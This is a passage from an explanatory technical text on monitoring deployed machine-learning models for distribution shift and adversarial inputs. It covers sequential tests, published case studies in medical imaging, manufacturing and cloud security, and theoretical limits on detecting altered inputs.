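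A Bonferroni correction requires a fixed number of tests, but a monitor has no planned end date. Control charts instead set the average number of windows between false alarms. The table compares three alarm rules for a window's average score, measured in standard deviations of the window averages. It assumes that these averages are independent and normally distributed, and that the shift raises the score. The cumulative sum chart is the one described earlier, with an alarm threshold of 5.

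| Rule | Windows between false alarms | Windows to detect a shift of 1 | Windows to detect a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests at the 5% level | 20 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Alarm above 3 standard deviations | 741 | 44 | 2 |
| Cumulative sum chart | about 940 | 10 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum chart detects the smaller shift four times as fast as the three-standard-deviation rule, with slightly fewer false alarms. The simpler rule is a little faster for a large, sudden change, so operators often use both.

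An operator who adds each day's data to the earlier data and retests all of it also risks false alarms. An ordinary p-value is valid for one test at a sample size chosen in advance. If the operator keeps testing until the p-value drops below 0.05, this will eventually happen even when nothing has changed.

Sequential tests allow this kind of continual checking. Some treat the evidence as a gambler's money. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of normal inputs, and the operator wants to know if that rate has doubled. The gambler starts with $1. Each flagged input multiplies the money by 2, and each unflagged input multiplies it by 18/19. If the flag rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. If the monitor raises an alarm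 when the money reaches $20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

If the flag rate doubles at the start, the total reaches 20 after about 150 inputs. But the total shrinks towards zero during a long normal period, so a later shift takes much longer to detect. After 1,000 normal inputs, detecting the same shift would take about 800 more inputs.

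The operator can fix this by resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With an alarm threshold of A, false alarms are then guaranteed to be at least A inputs apart on average. At a clinic with 300 X-rays a day, a threshold of 110,000 keeps false alarms at least a year apart on average. The clinic would still detect a doubled flag rate in about two days. This calculation assumes independent inputs, so it is less reliable when several images come from the same patient.

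### Changed inputs and worse predictions

An alarm can be correct even when the shift it detects is harmless. The faint noise in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, for example, may have left most predictions unchanged. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues constructed shifts that were certain to be harmless. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers whose last layer combines 1,024 features into a score for each disease. Some changes in the features cancel out. If a score is the sum of two features, for example, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the score the same.

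Badea and colleagues changed the features of 2,000 images in this way, at three strengths for each classifier. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A monitor that applied MMD to 64 PCA coordinates of the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while one that applied MMD to the classifier's outputs raised none.

They also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The PCA monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that could not affect the five diseases studied. A large part of the change that a feature monitor measures is therefore harmless, even when the image itself has changed.

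Badea and colleagues measured harm with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the disease, 0 if not). They tested whether each monitoring signal could predict how much an unfamiliar kind of alteration would worsen this score. Signals based on PCA predicted the harm no better than always guessing the average harm from other alterations. Estimates based on the change in the average predicted probabilities had less than half the error of that guess (0.0068 compared with 0.0148).

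The ranking changed with the definition of harm. MMD on the PCA coordinates best predicted a drop in the classifier's own AUROC, which measures how well the classifier ranks patients with a disease above those without it. The change in average probabilities predicted this drop less accurately than guessing the average drop would. Some alterations brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. Operators therefore have to define harm before they choose a monitor for it.

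The two classifiers had average AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on these images, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set. They kept both classifiers and disclosed that they had departed from this minimum. A follow-up with two better classifiers gave the same result for the harmless feature changes, but all the shifts were still artificial.

In the follow-up, Badea and colleagues also produced the opposite failure by adding a constant to every disease score while changing the features as little as possible. At the two larger strengths, the Brier score got worse and the output monitor raised an alarm every time, but the feature monitor never did. Neither monitor detects pure concept drift, as in the earlier example of a new guideline.

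A model can also make errors on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the operating conditions of a car designed for Europe, and a European sign that the model failed to learn because of its training. An input monitor may flag the Chinese sign but is unlikely to flag the European one if the reference set contains similar images.

### Tests based on disagreement between models

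Some methods try to ignore harmless shifts by using the deployed model or its training process in the test. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call a covariate shift harmful if the classifier can no longer be assumed to generalise to the new inputs. Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type on the original training data, but also reward it for contradicting the deployed classifier on a window of new inputs.
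2. Give the training data priority. With m new inputs, each contradiction is worth 1/(m + 1) of a correct answer on a training example. Contradicting all of ten new inputs is then worth 10/11, less than a single training example.
3. Train further classifiers to contradict the deployed one on the inputs where the earlier ones failed to. Record the share of the window that at least one of them contradicts.
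4. Repeat the procedure on a window of held-out normal inputs and compare the two shares.

Suppose a classifier was trained on X-rays of adults. A new classifier that disagrees with it on an ordinary adult image will tend to make mistakes on similar training images, and training penalises those mistakes. The new classifier can disagree on infant images with little penalty, because few training images resemble them. If new classifiers disagree with the original on 7 of 10 infant images but only 2 of 10 adult ones, the training data do not determine the right answers for infants.

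Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron outperformed existing methods on image and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten new inputs. It needs no labels for those inputs. But unlike an anomaly score, it needs the original labelled training data and training procedure, and enough computing power to train several classifiers for each window.

The test shows that similar classifiers could give different answers to the new inputs, but the deployed one may still happen to be right about infants. Like other tests that don't use labels, the Detectron cannot detect pure concept drift.

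A less demanding approach trains a second model to predict the deployed model's errors and tracks how many inputs it predicts the deployed model will get wrong. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version of one such method, by Amoukou and colleagues. Their error predictors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in the errors, which they considered too weak for a fair test. The approach works only if the error predictor still works after the shift, which an operator can't check without labels.

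### Tracking errors with some labels

A monitor that has some labels can measure harm directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests whether a model's risk has risen by more than the operator is willing to accept. Risk is the average of a chosen loss, for example 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one.

Suppose the error rate on held-out data from before deployment is 10%, with an upper confidence limit of 11%, and the operator tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points. As labels arrive, the monitor updates a lower confidence limit for the error rate in deployment and raises an alarm when this limit exceeds 13%. The limits are wide enough to be valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check after each new label without raising the false-alarm rate.

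This method raises no alarm for a shift that leaves the error rate within the tolerance, however much the inputs change. It can also detect concept drift, because each label shows whether the model was right.

The supply of labels limits how quickly a test can detect a rise in the error rate. A single test at the 5% level needs about 250 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, and about 70 for a rise from 10% to 20%. A clinic that labels ten random images a day would need about 25 days to detect the smaller rise and about a week to detect the larger one. A sequential test can raise an alarm early, but it usually needs more labels than a single planned test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem, with an expected delay that shrinks as the rise in risk grows.

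The labelled inputs must represent the whole stream. Kore and colleagues describe a triage tool whose alerts are wrong more often for women than for men. Suppose 20% of alerts for women are wrong and 8% of those for men. In a population that is 90% men, 9.2% of all alerts are wrong. If the population changes to 90% women, that figure rises to 18.8%. A hospital that still labels 90 cases from men and 10 from women each month would keep measuring 9.2%. An input monitor can detect the population change so that the hospital can adjust its sample.

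### Changes in what drives the predictions

In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) monitors each input variable's contribution to the predictions. He calls a change in the distribution of these contributions an explanation shift.

The Shapley value is a common measure of a variable's contribution. It averages the effect of adding the variable over all the orders in which the variables could be added. For a linear model with independent variables, it equals the variable's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If income has a weight of 3 and an applicant's income is 2 units above average, income contributes +6 to that applicant's score. A variable with a weight of zero contributes nothing, so changes in its distribution don't affect the monitor.

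Contributions can also reveal changes that cancel out in the predictions. Suppose a loan model weights income and savings equally, and new applicants have higher incomes but savings that are lower by the same amount. Their scores stay the same, but the contributions of both features change. In experiments on synthetic and real tabular data, Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changed model behaviour than methods based on the distributions alone.

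The method needs access to the model and extra computation for every input, but no labels for the new data. An alarm means that the model is using its inputs differently, which may or may not lower accuracy. This method, too, cannot detect pure concept drift. Kore and colleagues also warn that a growing body of statistical work disputes the use of SHAP values, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, to explain models.

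### Chest X-rays at the start of COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tested monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients of a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. They ran the tests retrospectively, so no alarm could affect patient care. At each step they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The most sensitive monitor applied MMD to an autoencoder's coordinates together with the classifier's outputs for 14 diagnoses.

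This monitor raised an alarm after the first wave of COVID-19 began and another after it ended, both with a delay. Some delay is unavoidable with a 30-day window. The second alarm is also a result of the design, since a return to normal looks like a shift when the reference period moves forward with time.

The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 diagnoses, stayed almost flat throughout, so the alarm came without a measured loss of accuracy. The shift may still have been harmful. COVID-19 was not among the diagnoses, so missed cases of it did not count as errors. The shift may also have corrupted the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports.

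When Kore and colleagues simulated a higher share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but results for individual diagnoses changed more. AUROC can also hide errors because it depends only on how a classifier ranks patients. If every predicted probability doubled, the AUROC would stay the same, but many more patients might exceed the threshold for treatment.

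The monitor's sensitivity varied greatly between patient groups. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. An increase in inpatients, the largest class of patient, was easier to detect than one in outpatients, so rarity alone does not explain these differences. An increase in men had to reach 40% to be detected with 4,000 images, and with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. A large hospital might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

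Kore and colleagues did not correct the p-values for repeated testing, so an isolated p-value below 0.05 in a long series is weak evidence of a shift. Alarms that follow a known event, such as the pandemic, are more convincing.

### A combined monitor for chest X-rays

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) combined several kinds of evidence into one measure of drift. They trained a classifier on X-rays from Stanford, then retrained its last layers on images taken at a Spanish hospital between 2007 and 2012. They replayed the hospital's images in date order, as if the classifier were in use, and tested the drift measure on 11,509 images from 2014.

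The monitor compares each window with a reference set, using the latent coordinates from a variational autoencoder, the classifier's predicted probabilities, and records such as the patient's age and the angle of the X-ray. It uses the KS test for numbers and the chi-squared test for category counts. Soin and colleagues found the p-values noisy, so they used the test statistics instead. The monitor standardises and weights these statistics, then adds them into a single number.

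Soin and colleagues report that this number tracked the classifier's AUROC closely, both over time and in simulated drifts. This suggests that a combined monitor can indicate performance when labels are missing. But a correlation over time does not show whether the monitor would have raised an alarm before the AUROC fell.

The data also make the AUROC uncertain. In early 2014, just as the test period began, the hospital's data set switched from labels generated by software to labels from radiologists. A change in the measured AUROC could therefore come from the labels rather than the classifier. Some diseases were also rare. The test year contained only 17 images with oedema, a build-up of fluid, so a monthly AUROC would be based on one or two cases.

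### Smudged prints and cracked bottles

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) studied two factory inspection systems that lost accuracy after deployment. One checks the printing on wooden popsicle sticks, and the other looks for defects in glass bottles. Engineers found that a damaged ink dispenser had begun to smudge the prints. In the bottle factory, ambient light had changed the images, and a new kind of defect had appeared.

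Abbassi and colleagues tested two filters for unreliable predictions. The first rejects images that the classifier labels with low confidence. The second compresses each image to 64 latent coordinates with a variational autoencoder, adds a summary of its colours, and uses an isolation forest to reject images unlike the training data. The table shows results on 356 popsicle images and 455 bottle images from production. The F1 score combines precision with the share of defects detected, and is high only when both are high.

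| | Popsicle sticks | Glass bottles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 before deployment | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| F1 in production | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Share of errors the confidence filter rejected | 30% | 7% |
| Share of errors the image filter rejected | 43% | 77% |
| Share of correct predictions the image filter rejected | 24% | 51% |

The classifier was confident in nearly all of its mistakes on bottles, so the confidence filter barely helped. The image filter caught most of these mistakes but also rejected half of the correct predictions. The classifier had judged 58% of the rejected bottle images correctly, so in this factory an unfamiliar image made an error more likely but was far from proof of one.

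The study cannot show whether a monitor would have given early warning, because the engineers collected both sets of production images when the systems were already performing badly. Accuracy fell further on the bottles (from about 94% to 67%) than on the sticks (from about 95% to 76%), but the F1 score fell further on the sticks. The image filter rejected 59% of the bottle images and 29% of the stick images, which matches the order of the losses in accuracy but not in F1.

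### Cloud logs after a software change

Software updates can make normal data look like an attack. In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) recorded the requests that programs on a cloud server make to its operating system. They simulated ordinary website visitors, carried out 20 kinds of attack, and trained detectors on the normal records. Here the anomaly detector is itself the deployed model, so a rise in false alarms is a loss of performance.

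The table shows results for a variational autoencoder trained on one version of the WordPress website software. The runtime is the software that starts and isolates programs on the server.

| Test data | Share of attacks detected | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same software as in training | 98.2% | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| Different website software (Joomla) | 99.95% | 86.7% | 0.995 |
| Older WordPress version (5.6) | 99.95% | 72.4% | 0.978 |
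| Different runtime (gVisor) | 99.95% | 50.2% | 0.738 |

After the runtime changed, the detector still caught almost every attack, but only because it flagged almost every record. The reported figures fit a test set that is half attacks, where flagging every record gives a precision of 50%. An operator who tracked only the share of attacks detected would see no problem.

Raising the threshold could not fully fix the detector, because its AUROC had fallen from 0.998 to 0.738. For the older WordPress version, the AUROC stayed high, so a new threshold would recover much of the lost precision.

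Attacks make up a far smaller share of records on real servers than in this test set. If half the test records are attacks, the detector's original precision of 99.8% implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.24%. At that rate, with one attack in 10,000 records, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, even without any change in the software. Yu and colleagues used simulated visitors on servers they had set up themselves, so the variety of normal behaviour in a live system could lower precision further.

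### When to refit the reference set

After a hospital replaces a scanner, every new image may differ from the reference set. The monitor then raises constant alarms about a change the staff already know about, which can hide a later fault. Refitting the monitor on images from the new scanner stops the alarms, but the classifier has still not been trained on such images.

The hospital should therefore first label a random sample of images from the new scanner. If the classifier is accurate enough on the sample, the hospital can refit the monitor alone. If not, it should retrain the classifier and then refit the monitor. Without this check, the refitted monitor could stop flagging inputs that the classifier regularly gets wrong.

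Retraining a classifier changes its features, so if a monitor uses them, the operator must recompute the features of every reference input, along with the PCA directions, neighbour distances and thresholds. The operator also needs fresh held-out data to set the thresholds and should restart any running total, because evidence collected against the old reference set no longer applies.

Yu and colleagues show that retraining an anomaly detector can help a lot. After the change to the gVisor runtime, the variational autoencoder's F1 score was 0.67, and retraining on a random half of the new training records raised it to 0.94. But retraining on too little data could make a detector worse. With a tenth of the records, chosen by a method that favours uncertain cases, the F1 score for another website application fell from 0.93 to 0.57. The plain autoencoder sometimes got worse even with all the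 new data, and its F1 score on that application fell from 0.90 to 0.82.

Before training, people had to check the new records for attacks. This was the main burden, since training took only about a minute on one graphics card.

Abbassi and colleagues tried to avoid manual labelling by retraining their classifiers on the classifiers' own predictions. When they used all the production images, the bottle classifier's F1 score fell from 76.6% to 71.4% on production data and from 93.3% to 80.2% on the original data. When they used only images that passed both filters, the scores rose to 79.1% and 93.8%, although about 15% of the labels that passed were still wrong. The production score was still below the 90% that the engineers required before deployment, and it was calculated partly on images used for retraining.

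Filtering also limits what the classifier can learn from retraining. The filter removes the images most unlike the old data, including those of the new bottle defect. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated rounds of this procedure would not teach the classifier defects unlike those it already knows. To learn those, it needs examples that someone has labelled.

Refitting on a fixed schedule is convenient, but it can hide a slow drift, as the earlier example of weekly comparisons showed. An operator can also keep the original reference set and compare new data with it. The comparison with the recent set detects sudden faults, and the comparison with the original set shows how far the data have moved since the model was last trained. If they have moved far, the operator can use a labelled sample to check whether accuracy has fallen.

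## Inputs designed to look normal

Accidental changes to a model's inputs, such as those caused by fog, a worn sensor or a new mix of patients, usually affect at least one of the numbers that a monitor measures. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model err, and that person can look for a change the monitor does not measure. The attacker needs to find such a change only once, so a gap in the monitor can do serious harm even if accidental changes almost never expose it.

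### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with the system's defences in mind.

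An informed attacker tries to fool the classifier without raising the monitor's anomaly score. An uninformed attacker tries only to fool the classifier and ignores the monitor, even if they know every weight of the classifier. In *Failing Loudly*, two-sample tests often detected adversarial images, but the method that generated those images did not take the tests into account.

Many real attackers may be unsophisticated. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing webpages that had marked 4,600 cases as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made with fairly simple image edits instead of mathematical optimisation. The count covers only cases marked for review, so it excludes any adversarial pages that the detector accepted.

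### Why uninformed attacks often stand out

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that PCA could expose some altered images. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept all the principal components instead of discarding the last ones. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training images, then used the variance of the last coordinates as the anomaly score. For CIFAR-10's small photographs, they used roughly the last 570 of 3,072 coordinates.

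Dividing by the standard deviation makes small changes visible in directions where normal images hardly vary. An attacker who ignores the monitor has no reason to avoid those directions. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) adds that people would notice changes to the main components, so inconspicuous changes tend to fall in the others.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested two kinds of alteration on three image datasets. The score detected the cruder kind with an AUROC of 1.00 on all three. For the finer kind, the AUROC was 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on MNIST's handwritten digits. The digits are probably an unusually easy case. Their corner pixels are black in nearly every image, so some directions have almost no variance and any change along them produces a very large score.

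They also tried to produce altered images with ordinary scores. They found none for MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. This is some evidence that such images are hard to produce, but a different search might succeed, and they warned that future attacks might bypass their detectors completely. Detectors of this family have since failed in tests against attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

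### Why compression cannot give a guarantee

Many inputs compress to the same values, which is why Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their method as a defence against attackers. A small colour photograph, for example, has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows 2^24,576 different images. If a monitor compresses each image to 32 numbers of 32 bits, there are only 2^1,024 possible results. On average, 2^23,552 images share each result, whether or not the compression is linear.

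Most of those images are meaningless noise, and a monitor that also checks the reconstruction error would reject many of them. But the reconstruction error adds only one number. With PCA, all images with the same 32 coordinates and the same reconstruction error lie on a 3,039-dimensional sphere around the reconstructed image, so an image can still vary in many ways without changing anything the monitor measures.

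The deployed model might still answer correctly everywhere on the sphere, so this does not prove that any of the hidden variation causes errors. A guarantee against attackers would require correct answers on every input the monitor accepts, which is much harder to establish than a low error rate on typical inputs.

### What each score leaves unconstrained

Each score permits changes of a different shape:

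- **PCA.** The reconstruction error leaves the kept directions free, and T² leaves the discarded ones free. Using both confines inputs to a bounded region.
- **Autoencoders.** The reconstruction error leaves an input's position on the decoder's curved surface free. Bouman and Heskes warn that attackers could exploit the parts of this surface that lie away from the normal data.
- **LOF.** An input far from all reference points gets a high score, so LOF leaves no direction entirely free in the coordinates it uses. But it allows movement between neighbouring reference points. With reference points at 0, 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, every input between 20 and 30 has an LOF of exactly 1. If the points were 1 apart, the corresponding gap would be only 1 wide.

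A threshold high enough to let normal images through must also let some slightly altered ones through. In PCA, an alteration cannot change the length of the residual (the square root of Q) by more than its own length. If a normal image has a residual of length 1 and the threshold is 1.5, no alteration shorter than 0.5 can trigger an alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel's scaled score allows less change in low-variance directions, but its threshold must still be high enough to let normal images through.

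### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an altered input is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly if computing time is no constraint, even though a detector can reject the input without working out what it shows. Tramèr (2021) proves this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

The proof concerns a classifier that may also reject inputs. This detector is robust on an example at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

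1. It classifies the unaltered input correctly. Rejecting it counts as an error.
2. For every altered version within distance ε, it either gives the correct class or rejects the input.

An ordinary classifier, which cannot reject anything, is robust at a given distance if it gives the correct class for every version within that distance. Tramèr shows that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. Suppose the classifier receives an altered input that lies within ε/2 of the original:

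1. If the detector accepts the altered input, use the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original input is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts the input, its answer is correct.

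The same principle applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the closer valid message.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. It may reject more unaltered inputs, so its accuracy on them can be lower than the classifier's.

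### Why the result casts doubt on large claims

The constructed classifier would usually be far too slow to use, because searching all nearby inputs is intractable for a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit current robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered inputs with their correct labels, can reach 100% accuracy on altered versions of CIFAR-10's training images. On new images altered by up to 4/255 of the pixel range, the best classifier he cites reached only about 79%. A detector that could be used to build a much more robust classifier would therefore be a major breakthrough, even if that classifier were slow.

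He checked 14 published detectors in this way. For detectors that reported only error rates, he added the false-alarm rate, the share of altered inputs missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the share of examples handled incorrectly. For one detector, Raghuram and colleagues reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which would mean it handled at least 56% of examples correctly. The best classifier he knew of handled 10% correctly against alterations half as large.

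Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results implied at least 76% robust accuracy, compared with 30% for the best ImageNet classifier at half the distance. This comparison is rough because Hendrycks and Gimpel used Tiny-ImageNet, which has smaller images. A detector by Lee and colleagues, based on the Mahalanobis distance between network features, implied 81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 59% for the best classifier then known.

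Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the studies tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as evidence about all attacks. Some studies, including the one by Raghuram and colleagues, tested adaptive attacks, but those attacks were probably too weak to find the worst case.

Results for provably robust methods closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a provably robust classifier handled 39% of images correctly at a distance of 4/255, and a provably robust detector handled 37% correctly at 8/255. At twice these distances, the classifier handled 33% correctly and the detector 32%.

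### Limits of the result

The theorem does not show that any particular detector fails. A detector with surprising results might be a real breakthrough, and a fast detector that only matched the slow construction would still be useful. Tramèr's proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it changes, does not satisfy that inequality.

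The theorem also does not limit the detection of accidental shifts. It applies to systems that must give a correct answer or reject the input for every possible alteration within ε, whereas a fog monitor only has to recognise fog. The high AUROCs for thick fog and artificial rain in the driving benchmark therefore don't warrant the suspicion that Tramèr applies to claims about attackers.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies a setting the theorem does not cover. The attacker can submit any inputs, and both sides have limited computing power. The defender compares the share of flagged inputs in a batch with the normal share, much like a monitor that tests windows of inputs.

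Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of two properties. Either some defence works against every attacker with roughly the square root of the defender's computing resources, or some attack works against every defender with roughly the square root of the attacker's. Such an attack makes the defender misclassify most of a batch of inputs while flagging about as many as usual. Assuming that public-key encryption is secure, they also construct tasks for which such an attack exists. For those tasks, no anomaly score that a defender with the smaller budget can compute gives a guarantee against the attack, even when the monitor pools many inputs. But the tasks are artificial, and the proof does not show which property a practical task such as reading X-rays has.

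Gluch and colleagues cite a guarantee by Goldwasser and others (2020) that holds under other assumptions. The learner sees the whole unlabelled batch before answering and may decline to answer some inputs. It makes few errors on the inputs it answers and declines few normal ones, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The guarantee applies to classes of classifiers with bounded VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class can produce. Modern neural networks have a very large VC dimension, so the guarantee probably requires too much data to be practical for them.

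### Testing against informed attackers

NIST recommends testing every defence against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have often published defences that held only against weak ones. To test an input monitor this way, the testers need full knowledge of its score, threshold and reference set. The monitor's detection rate in such a test is more informative than its rate against attacks not designed to evade it, although a stronger attacker might still evade it more often than the testers did.

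Many studies do not specify an attacker. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews security research that uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data and another learns to tell it from real data. Of 200 publications on detection, 179 had a general or unspecified main threat. The review concludes that high detection rates in such studies are limited evidence of protection against a clearly defined attacker.

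### Combining detectors and training them to be robust

Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that an attacker can satisfy any single narrow measure but may need a more conspicuous alteration to satisfy several at once, so they recommend combining different detectors. They tested part of this argument by requiring altered images to produce ordinary-looking class probabilities. The average size of the alteration rose from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82, depending on how strict the requirement was, but the search for alterations that met it still succeeded for 63% to 83% of images.

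They did not test a combination against an attacker who knew all its parts. Warren He and colleagues (2017), whom Tramèr cites, found that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. Tramèr's theorem also applies to combinations, because a set of detectors that rejects an input when any member flags it is itself a detector. Each added detector can also raise the false-alarm rate.

Another response is to train autoencoders differently. Bouman and Heskes describe a method by Salehi and colleagues (2021) that trains the encoder to give altered normal inputs nearly the same latent coordinates as the originals. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this makes an autoencoder reliable, because in their own experiments constructed anomalies were close to normal data in latent space. Astrid and colleagues (2021, 2024) add noise to normal inputs and train the network to rebuild the originals. Bouman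 and Heskes call the benchmark results promising but note that the studies did not measure how much of the gain came from rebuilding distant anomalies less accurately.

An operator can also make the deployed model more robust, to rely less on the monitor. NIST names three approaches that have remained effective: adversarial training; randomised smoothing, which takes the most common prediction over many noisy copies of an input; and formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a network. All three require extra computation, and the first two usually lower accuracy on normal inputs.

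### Protecting the reference set

Anyone who can change the reference set can influence what the monitor treats as normal. If the monitor automatically refits on recent inputs, everyone who sends it data has some of this influence. For training data, NIST recommends access controls, records of where the data came from, checks that nobody has altered the data, and procedures that remove suspicious examples. The same measures suit a reference set. Removing suspicious examples works better when they make up a fairly large share of the data than when there are only a few well-hidden ones.

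The fitting method can also limit the influence of a few bad examples. Ordinary PCA finds directions of high variance, and a single extreme value can change the variance greatly. The values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 2, and replacing the last value with 100 raises it to about 1,617. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, is 1 in both cases.

For a PCA monitor of network traffic, Rubinstein and colleagues chose directions that maximise the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. They also based the threshold on a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a normal distribution. Such methods still depend on most of the data being sound. Madani and Vlajic, who built an autoencoder to detect network intrusions, assumed that malicious examples made up less than 2% of the data. If an operator cannot justify such an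 assumption, it matters even more to check new data before refitting and to keep the original reference set, as advised earlier.
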